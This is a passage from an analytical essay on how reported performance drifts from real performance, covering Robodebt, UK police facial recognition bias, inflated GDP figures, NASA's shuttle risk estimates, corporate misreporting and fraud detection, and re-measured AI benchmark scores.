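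The Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By then the government had settled a class action. The government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and it agreed to refund the roughly A$751 million they had paid, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. The departments still held most of the evidence when the claimants accepted those terms. In September 2025, after the Commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

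### Police facial recognition: the December 2025 results

Police facial recognition produces a list of people who might be the suspect, whereas Horizon and Robodebt produced figures that officials treated as facts. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in custody on the Police National Database. It gives each photograph a similarity score and lists those above a *threshold*. A higher threshold keeps more innocent people off the list but misses more of the people the police are looking for. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

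The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, commissioned a test of the software from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national institute for measurement. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) describes how researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and added about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally by sex and ethnic group. They then ran 3,513 searches for people in this collection and 3,914 for people not in it, for whom any name the software listed was a false match.

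With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared when the NPL set thresholds and searched for people who were not there:

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
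| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, searches with a picture of a Black woman returned a false match almost 100 times as often as those with a picture of a white woman. That ratio is imprecise, because the rate for white women is 0.1% with a standard error of 0.1 points, and only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. The difference is still far too large to be chance. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so an average for all Black people would greatly understate the rate for Black women. At 0.70, the ratio between Black and white women falls to about five, but the software returns false matches for most Black women.

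Even at a threshold of 0.90, where the software made no false matches, its success rate differed by race. It found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A missed match can also do harm, since some of those searches might be for a missing person.

A false match puts a stranger on the list of matches at risk, usually someone from the same group as the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the mix of people whom police search for can affect the list more than the software's bias does. But when it adjusted the results to match the mix of people arrested in England and Wales, with a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked false matches and about 1% of the arrests it used, while Asian men made up 27% and about 7%, a difference that the mix of searches cannot explain.

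### The threshold goes up and comes down again

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year when the results came out. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council learned of the NPL's findings in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

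The forces had a serious argument that a threshold that loses 8% of true matches in the test might lose many more in police work. The NPL's volunteers posed for clear photographs, and a blurred picture from a shop camera will often score lower even when the right person is in the database. Some of the people missed would be dangerous.

But the 56% and 14% figures count all possible matches, including false ones. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is on the database. If this held for real searches, and the higher threshold was no stricter than 0.90, at which the test still found 92%, then at most about 15% of searches could have been for people on the database. A larger share would have produced possible matches in more than 14% of searches. At the old setting, nearly three-quarters of the searches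 that returned a possible match would therefore have returned only the wrong people. If that share is too high, the software must be finding far fewer than 99% of the right people in practice. It is therefore hard to accept both the police case for the lower threshold and the Home Office's figure, unless most of the lost leads were false.

The 99% figure comes from a test with good photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one. At the same threshold, each extra photograph in the database adds another chance of a false match. A reader of the Home Office's summary would reasonably take 99% as the success rate of police searches, but nobody has shown that it is. To justify the lower threshold, the police would need to compare how many correct identifications each setting produced and how many innocent people it listed.

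### "A limited set of circumstances"

The Home Office wrote that the software was more likely to list some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". This was a half-truth. The false matches in the NPL's test did come from one kind of search, for people who were not in the collection, but such searches are an ordinary part of police work because police cannot know in advance whether an unknown suspect is on the database. The Home Office and the police chiefs also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower fit the 99% claim, and at 0.80 one in ten searches with a picture of a Black woman gave a false match. The Home Office published the full results alongside its statement, so a careful reader could work out most of this.

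Its main defence is that people check every match. A trained operator and then an investigating officer review the list, and the police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. These are real safeguards that subpostmasters did not have, but the NPL did not test them. Reviewing the list is difficult because the software selects the strangers who look most like the suspect. If Black women are mistakenly listed more often, reviewers have to reject more of them to produce equal results.

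Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. That is some reassurance, but it leaves out people whom the police questioned and released, who might never learn why the police had called. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, who are elected police and crime commissioners or their deputies, said in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (2025) that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". The government later asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones said in *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that the inspection would begin by the end of March 2026.

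### Who had not been told

According to the same answer, in March 2024 the NPL gave the Home Office draft findings that showed a possible bias. Ministers heard of them in October 2024. The final report arrived in April 2025 and was published that December. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office's own tests in 2022, after an upgrade, had already found more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

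The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", despite the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The police commissioners complained that nobody had told the affected communities or leading figures in the field either.

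The Home Office told the regulator, the ICO, nothing for 20 months, even though police chiefs found the results solid enough during that time to change the threshold. It could reasonably have waited for the NPL to check its draft before announcing anything to the public, but that does not explain why it didn't tell the ICO. A confidential warning would have taken little effort and let the ICO ask about the decision to change the threshold back.

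When a member of the House of Lords asked about this, Hanson, another Home Office minister, gave a true but incomplete answer in *Biometrics* (2025). He said that the department had briefed the ICO on the findings "ahead of its publication". The briefing took place about a week before publication. He also said that independent testing helps ensure that police use software at settings where bias is negligible. Testing had identified such a setting for this software, but the police had abandoned it.

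The Home Office did commission the test, publish unflattering results and buy a replacement, so it responded much better than the Post Office. It says the new software, from Idemia, can run at settings with no statistically significant bias. Updating the old software might have helped sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and quotes the maker, Cognitec, as saying its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. The NPL's report covers only the older version, so it doesn't confirm Cognitec's claim.

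In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could examine a decision to lower a threshold if the police had to report the change and the error rates at both settings.

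## How the gap grows over time

A gap between reported performance and performance in use can start small and widen for years, sometimes without anyone intending it. A developer may calculate each new figure from an inflated old one. Bad news may get lost before it reaches the people who speak for an organisation. The system or its users may change while the published figure stays the same. Staff who tolerate one fault may judge the next by that lower standard, and an error may become too damaging to admit. Most of the evidence comes from national statistics, company accounts and the US space shuttle, where gaps grew over years or decades.

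### Growth on an inflated base

In a *ratchet*, each inflated figure is the base for the next. Suppose Larkspur's maker says every year that the program can process 10% more photographs an hour, when the real improvement is 5%. If it starts at 100 photographs, after five years the reported figure is 161 and the real one is 128. In general,

overstatement after n years = ((1 + r) / (1 + g))ⁿ − 1

where r is the reported yearly growth and g the real growth. Here the figure is 26% too high after five years and 59% too high after ten, although the maker never exaggerates more in any one year than it did in the first.

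The gap grows this way only if the maker calculates each figure from the previous one and inflates it every time. If the maker exaggerated once and then reported true growth, the figure would stay about 5% too high. If somebody timed the program in the fifth year and the maker published the result, the gap would close. Ratchets are therefore more likely where measuring from scratch is difficult.

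A country's total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is difficult to measure from scratch. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official figures with satellite measurements of each country's brightness at night, which increases with economic activity and is hard for a government to fake. Across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, the same increase in light went with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a country that grows by 2% and reports 2.7%. If it did so every year for 21 years and nobody corrected the total, its reported GDP would end up about 15% too high.

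Martinez found that light still tracked output differently in autocracies after allowing for many features of each country, including its economic structure and level of development. The difference was also larger when a government had more reason to exaggerate. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), lists years of low growth, the run-up to elections and the period after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. If the difference came from street lighting rather than misreporting, it would probably not follow this pattern. The size of the effect is less certain, since the earlier version estimated that growth was inflated by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3.

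The older satellite instruments also blurred their images and recorded bright city centres as no brighter than the suburbs, according to *Lost in Translation?* (2025), a review of economic research that uses night-time light. Their data work better for whole countries than for villages or districts, so these flaws are a smaller problem for Martinez than for many other researchers.

A study of China provides evidence against new exaggeration of official growth after 2012, but little evidence about exaggeration that was already there. On the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) built an alternative growth index from bank loans, electricity production and rail freight, giving more weight to the measures that best tracked night-time light across Chinese provinces. From 2012 on, their index was never appreciably below official growth. But they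 had set it to match the level and trend of official growth before 2012, so a government that had always reported 2% growth as 2.7% would pass this test.

Democracies may exaggerate too. Chan, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, and co-authors found that over-reported growth in democracies came before rises in support for the government. If democracies do exaggerate, Martinez's comparison captures only how much more autocracies exaggerate, and 35% could be too low. None of these studies tracked how a statistics office produced a particular figure, but they give good reason to think that some governments overstate growth year after year. If they do, the gap between reported and actual total output widens each year.

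### What gets lost on the way up

An organisation can also lose bad news between the staff who see it and the managers who speak to the public. If each of five layers of management drops 30% of the known faults it hears about, only about 17% (0.7⁵) reach the top, even though no single layer has hidden most of them. Suppose engineers find 20 faults a year and nobody fixes them. After five years the engineers know of 100, and the top managers have heard of 17.

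The calculation assumes that each layer makes its own cut and that the top has no other source of information, but one engineer who attends the top meeting could bypass all five layers. The result is also very sensitive to the size of the cut. If each layer drops only 10% of the faults it receives, 59% reach the top.

The best-known evidence comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher risks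 coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

He also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which played no part in the accident:

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
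| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The managers' estimate of the risk was over 300 times lower than that of the Marshall engineers who reported to them. The test record was closer to the engineers' estimate. The engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, equal to 500 missions for one engine. Only three of those failures came in the second half, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. He therefore would not put the risk below 1 in 500, even before counting the known problems that NASA had not solved.

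These numbers do not show a steady loss at each layer, though. Rocketdyne's engineers, who were closest to the engines, were far more optimistic than Marshall's. Feynman's interviews were also partly informal, so the estimates are the opinions of whoever he spoke to. The managers' figure may not have started from the engineers' figure. A NASA safety document argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

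There is some direct evidence of filtering. The congressional auditor GAO recounts that the commission criticised some NASA managers for trying to resolve potentially serious problems internally instead of reporting them to higher levels. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who has studied NASA's decisions for decades, rejects the idea that individuals kept the bad news from the top. In *System Effects*, she writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring damage and its history, but not everyone knew how serious it was. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, and the upper levels depended on the project engineers for their evidence. When those engineers judged the damage safe to fly with, their conclusion went up the hierarchy along with the facts. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*.

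Vaughan's account fits the O-rings better than the simple arithmetic does. It also suggests that passing on more reports is not enough. After Challenger, NASA let engineers take part in every level of the launch review, so fewer facts should have been lost. But in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to foam that broke off and struck the vehicle, a problem everyone knew about and had judged acceptable.

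### An old figure for a changed system

*Drift* occurs when the system or its users change but nobody updates the published figure, as when clinics changed cameras and Larkspur's maker didn't revise its sales page. If sensitivity falls by 3 points a year, the figure on the page will be 15 points too high after five years. Drift misleads readers only if the change affects what the figure measures, so a new camera that just makes appointments faster doesn't make a sensitivity figure wrong.

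The shuttle's engines show how a change in use can make a figure obsolete. NASA had been running them at 104% of rated power and planned to go up to 109% to lift heavier loads. Feynman reports that, judging from some data on the materials, turbine blades would crack in about half the time at 109%. A blade life measured at 104% would therefore be about twice the true figure at 109%. NASA's engineers did convert their times to the higher setting, but nobody had studied how much uncertainty this added.

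The overall risk changed too. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis, used what was learned from 30 years of flights to recalculate the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at various points in the programme. collectSPACE, a space news site, reports the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with Challenger. If those figures are right, even the engineers who estimated 1 in 100 were about ten times too optimistic.

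Drift can also narrow the gap between reported and actual performance. The shuttle's recalculated risk fell as well as rose over the years as NASA changed the vehicle, and a high early estimate can come to overstate the risk of an improved system. But the shuttle is weak evidence about outdated figures, because NASA calculated the early risks decades later and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been far too low from the start.

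### Exceptions that become the rule

An organisation *normalises exceptions* when it tolerates a fault and then judges the next fault against the one it tolerated. Suppose a safety limit is 100 and managers accept results up to 10% over the last accepted value. After seven exceptions, they could be accepting 195. Nobody approved nearly doubling the limit, and nobody would have approved it in one step. This happens only when people compare each new result with the last exception, because they would notice the difference much sooner if they compared it with the original limit.

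NASA's engineers had not designed the O-rings to erode, but on some flights hot gas eroded them, in one case a third of the way through the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when somebody cut it one radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The crack means that the design has failed, and nobody knows how deep the next one will be.

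Officials also argued that earlier flights with damaged rings had returned safely, but this was weak evidence that the risk was low. The shuttle flew 24 missions before Challenger without losing one. The chance of this was 79% if the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, so the safe flights gave little reason to prefer one figure over the other. With the risks that NASA later calculated, the chance was only about 7%, so either the programme had been lucky or the later estimate is somewhat too high.

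NASA similarly loosened its rules for certifying the engines. At first it seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. It later applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. If a crack counted as a failure, as it did for the US aviation regulator, the original safety margin would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. About two-thirds of the blade sets that ran longer than this had cracks, and cracks appeared at 1,150 seconds in some later experiments.

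NASA then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that this might be reasonable if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that NASA knew this. For somebody outside NASA, changing the definition had the same effect as inflating a score, because it kept the record perfect.

Vaughan explains why competent engineers accepted such changes. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which convinced the engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, while others became so common that they looked like normal operation. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty that the engineers added to the joints, which seemed to work because the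 shuttle kept coming back.

Her evidence is detailed, but it comes from two disasters at one agency. The second case is not an independent test of her theory, because she worked for the board that investigated Columbia, and the board compared its findings with her earlier research on Challenger. NASA did ground the shuttle for faults it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Habit also can't fully explain the decision to launch Challenger, because engineers had warned about the cold. According to Columbia Magazine, the engineers lacked enough data to persuade the managers.

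The shuttle's flight software shows that standards do not have to slip. It had more than 250,000 lines of code. After the developers tested a new version, a separate group tested it again as a suspicious customer would. Any error found at that stage was considered very serious, and the group had found only about six. Feynman saw no sign that standards were slipping, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they were expensive and the software had been so reliable.

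### When a correction would undo earlier decisions

People may also stick to a figure out of *commitment*, meaning that admitting an error would undo what they have already done with it. An admission about Horizon would have put convictions in doubt, and one about Robodebt would have meant refunds. Refunds grow the longer people wait. If an agency wrongly bills 1,000 people $500 each month, it owes $500,000 after one month and $12 million after two years. Commitment is strongest when the decisions are hard to reverse and the person who could admit the error would also be blamed for it. A new manager who had no part in the decisions has less reason to defend them.

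In company accounts, commitment and the ratchet can work together. Suppose a company has real sales of $100 million every year but wants to show growth. It reports $105 million in the first year by counting $5 million of the second year's sales early. That leaves $95 million for the second year, so to report $110 million it must take $15 million from the third. To report $115 million in the third year, it must take $30 million from the fourth. If the managers then reported the fourth year honestly, they would show sales of only $70 million and have to explain the drop.

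Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, found signs of this pattern in 49 companies whose accounts led to SEC enforcement between 1996 and 2003. They classed 13 of the cases as fraud, because the SEC described personal gain as the main motive and made at least one executive give up money. The other 36 mostly involved attempts to meet a budget or a forecast. They think the first misstatement in those 36 cases came from optimism. The manager either misjudged honestly or exaggerated a little, expecting later profits to cover it. When the profits didn't come, the manager misstated the accounts deliberately. The median misstatement grew by 18% between the first and second years and by another 26% between the second and third, although many cases did not last three years.

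To check whether the companies had simply had worse luck than others, Schrand and Zechman matched each of the 36 with a company of similar size in the same industry that had faced no such action. With the misstatements removed, median income fell by 38% in the first year at the companies that misreported and by 31% at the others. Both groups had a bad year, and the difference between them was not large.

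In the 13 frauds, by contrast, the misstatements did not grow steadily, and they continued even after the business had begun to recover. Executives covering up an optimistic mistake could have stopped at that point, so commitment explains these cases less well.

A serious weakness of the study is that its sample comes from SEC enforcement cases. A large and growing misstatement is easier to catch than a small one, and a manager who made an optimistic error and quietly corrected it the next year would probably never appear in it. The study shows how misstatements grew in these cases, but not how often optimism leads to enforcement.

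The evidence that overconfident executives cause the problem is also mixed. In the matched comparison, the executives' education and sex generally made no significant difference. The results were clearer in a larger sample, where 67% of the companies with enforcement cases had an overconfident executive by one measure, compared with 45% of observations from other companies. That measure was based on how long chief executives kept stock options they could have cashed in. But *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) found that a closely related measure is also associated with lower ability, so some of the executives may have been less capable rather than more confident.

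NASA's long avoidance of risk estimates may be another case of commitment. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA paper, says that early risk estimates for the Moon programme were disturbingly high and that the agency stopped making them to avoid alarming the public. NASA then designed the shuttle without them. After Challenger, a formal analysis put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100. Managers' estimates of the risk had been about a thousand times lower than engineers'. Feynman suggested that managers might have claimed near-perfect reliability to keep their government funding, or that they might have believed it, which would mean they were badly out of touch with their own engineers.

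### Faster releases and ageing tests

AI developers can rerun most benchmarks whenever they like, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a shuttle flight, whereas NASA could not fly a few thousand shuttles to measure the chance of losing one. AI developers also replace their models quickly. In 2025, the leading developers averaged about one release a month each. A developer usually tests each new model afresh, so an inflated score for the old model isn't used as the basis for the new model's score. If a score does drift out of date, the model it describes may soon have few users.

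The gap can still grow through relative claims. Suppose a developer claims that each of four successive models makes 30% fewer errors than the last, when the true reduction is 20%. A customer who multiplies the claims will think errors have fallen to 24% of the original rate. They have fallen to only 41%, so the newest model makes 1.7 times as many errors as the customer expects. One direct measurement of the error rate would reveal this.

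Measuring again helps only if the test is still sound, and the answers to public benchmarks keep leaking. Suppose each new model is 3 points better than the last, but its score rises by 5 because more answers have leaked. After four new models, the score is 8 points too high, although the developer has tested every one of them. SWE-bench Verified became less accurate partly in this way, as models learned its published fixes. A developer that repeats an old test every month may have recent scores that are less accurate than its first ones. New questions, or questions the developer has kept private, avoid most of this problem.

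Short model lifetimes also don't help customers who keep old software, such as the hospitals that stayed with the first version of Epic's sepsis model or the UK police with their outdated facial recognition software. Drift is a bigger danger for these systems than for a chatbot, because patients, cameras and local practices can change several times before anyone replaces the software.

Frequent releases could make normalised exceptions worse, because the exceptions build up with each decision rather than each year. If a developer released a model every month and each time accepted a safety result 10% worse than the last, within seven months it would be accepting results nearly twice its original limit. It could prevent this by comparing every model with that original limit.

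Filtering matters less where outsiders can test a public model themselves, because their results don't pass through the developer's management. But outsiders can't directly examine a developer's internal incidents, so they still depend on what its staff pass on.

Commitment may also be weaker for AI models, because an error in a model's score is easier to admit once the developer has stopped selling that model. Developers can change their minds about a benchmark quickly, as OpenAI did about SWE-Bench Pro. But investments and contracts based on a figure can outlast the model it described. If the SEC's allegations about Nate are true, its founder could not have corrected the claimed automation rate without telling investors that one of their reasons for investing was false.

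## How gaps come to light

How quickly a gap comes to light depends largely on who can see the system and its records, and on whether those people have a reason to speak. Four days after the Cruise crash, a news story revealed that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but Horizon's faults took about 20 years to come out fully in court.

| Route | What it can show | What it needs | Delay in one case |
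|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring again | Whether a figure holds up, but seldom why it doesn't | The system and similar test conditions | o3 on FrontierMath: four months |
| Statistical analysis | Patterns across many figures, but seldom which one is false | Published figures and something to compare them with | Autocracies' growth figures for 1992–2013: at least four years |
| Archived pages and fine print | Claims that changed, or that the small print contradicts | A saved copy and a careful reader | GPT-6 Astra's launch scores: a day or more |
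| Insiders | What the organisation knew | Somebody willing to talk | Llama 4's benchmark variants: nine months |
| Journalists and records requests | Internal documents and several people's accounts | Sources, or a legal right to documents | UK police facial recognition: more than a year |
| Accidents | That a failure can happen, but not how often | No access, but somebody may get hurt | Space shuttle: 24 safe flights before the first loss |
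| Court disclosure | Records that their owner would not release | A lawsuit, or an inquiry with legal powers | Horizon: about 20 years |

These delays come from cases that somebody uncovered, so they probably make discovery look quicker than it usually is.

The routes also reveal different things. Road tests showed that Volkswagen's cars broke the emissions limit, but only the company's admission and internal records established that its engineers had intended this. An insider can often supply evidence of intent much sooner than a court can, though usually from only one part of the organisation. Public-records laws generally cover only public bodies, so a journalist can use them to ask a police force about its software but not a private company about its tests.

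An accident gives very rough information about performance. One loss in 25 shuttle flights is compatible with a true risk from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. The loss was enough to discredit the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, but it could not have settled a dispute between engineers over whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 20.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on which routes of discovery work comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines US companies with more than $750 million in assets. It starts with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and removes those against small or foreign companies, those that judges dismissed, those that settled for under $3 million, and others that seemed to have little merit. This leaves 216 alleged frauds.

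They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had prompted the revelation. This was not always the person who became famous for it. The press called Sherron Watkins the whistleblower at the energy company Enron, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* because its reporting came first. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have reasons to stay hidden, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against a company had risen unusually high in the three months before the news broke.

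In 64 cases the company itself brought the problem into the open, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The other 152 break down as follows:

| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
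| SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Others | About 5% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose duties include checking what companies tell investors, together exposed fewer than one in five of the frauds. Employees and industry regulators did better, probably because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while a short seller or an SEC lawyer has to go looking for it. Reporters have more to gain from exposing a big fraud than a small one, and the media's share rose to almost a quarter when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

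Money also seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, somebody who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American healthcare, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for several other differences between healthcare and other industries. Employees who won such cases collected $46.7 million on average.

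In 45% of the fraud cases that employees exposed, they did not give their names. Among those who did, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Auditors had a financial reason to keep quiet, because half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud somebody else exposed.

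The study found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave employees after the Enron scandal had any effect. The auditors' share of cases rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, after a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. General alarm after Enron could also explain some of the rise. In a later summary, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) recommend extending financial rewards to people who report other kinds of corporate fraud.

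The percentages have limits. All the cases ended without a verdict, so some may have been careless mistakes rather than fraud. If an employee secretly tipped off a newspaper, the study would count the media as the source, so the employees' share may be too low. The study also covers only frauds that came out. If employees are good at exposing small frauds but it takes a court to expose large ones, for example, the study would include few of the large ones.

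### How much stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many corporate frauds are never exposed. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large US companies, and it collapsed after Enron's fraud came out in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, along with journalists and short sellers, had strong reasons to look for fraud at these companies.

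Suppose Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. Then

share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The researchers counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so companies could not have changed their behaviour in response to the scrutiny. The published totals imply that frauds were detected through auditors at 7 of the 353 former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 of the 2,404 other companies (0.6%), so the rate at the other companies was 0.29 times the rate at the former Andersen clients. For corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors, the counts were 51 and 117, and the ratio was 0.34.

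Combining the two measures gives a best estimate that 33% of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

The comparison depends heavily on whether Andersen's clients resembled other companies. They were no worse than other companies in 1998–2000 on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. Twice as many of them were utilities, an industry that might have attracted attention after Enron for reasons unrelated to its auditors, but the results changed little when the researchers left out particular industries. The researchers also repeated the comparison for frauds that came out in 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

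The other assumption, that scrutiny exposed every fraud, is almost certainly false. If scrutiny missed some, the share that normally comes out is below a third. The estimate could also be too low. A new auditor who feared becoming the next Andersen may have insisted on corrections that a calmer one would reasonably have considered unnecessary, and the formula would count these as hidden misconduct.

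The researchers also estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They divided 3.4%, the share committing an alleged fraud that later came out, by 0.33, the estimated share of fraud that comes to light. The 0.33 is based on misconduct that auditors are likely to catch. The ratio for securities fraud as a whole was 0.47, which would give about 7%, but that ratio may be too high because new auditors have little chance of discovering, say, a price-fixing agreement. Both figures are estimates of alleged fraud, since the data do not establish intent.

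These numbers are for large American companies more than 20 years ago. The hidden share could be much smaller for AI benchmark scores, because anyone with access to the model and the questions can rerun the test, while an outsider can't recount a company's sales.

### Eight scores, measured again

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with its own. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested, and these models were released between 2023 and 2025.

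| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error | Smallest difference that would register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
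| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7 and Epoch AI measured 84.5. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives

z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55

If the two scores differed only by chance, a gap at least this large would appear about 59% of the time. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which requires z above 1.96 or below −1.96. GPT-5's difference would have been significant only if OpenAI had reported a score of at least 88.9. None of the eight differences was larger than one standard error, so none came close to significance.

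Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. The data rule out gross exaggeration of these scores, because the test would almost certainly have flagged a developer that added 10 points. But if OpenAI had added 3 points to GPT-5's score, a test with a standard error of 2.2 would have flagged it only a little over a quarter of the time.

Pooling the models gives a more sensitive test. Mistral had not reported its own score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the other seven scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. That range is consistent with completely honest reporting, but also with developers routinely adding 2 points by choosing a favourable prompt or the better of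 two runs.

Comparing results question by question could probably detect much smaller gaps without further testing, if developers published their models' answers. The standard error of 2 to 3 points seems to come largely from which questions happen to be in the set. The developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so this variation affects both scores equally, and a question-by-question comparison would remove it.

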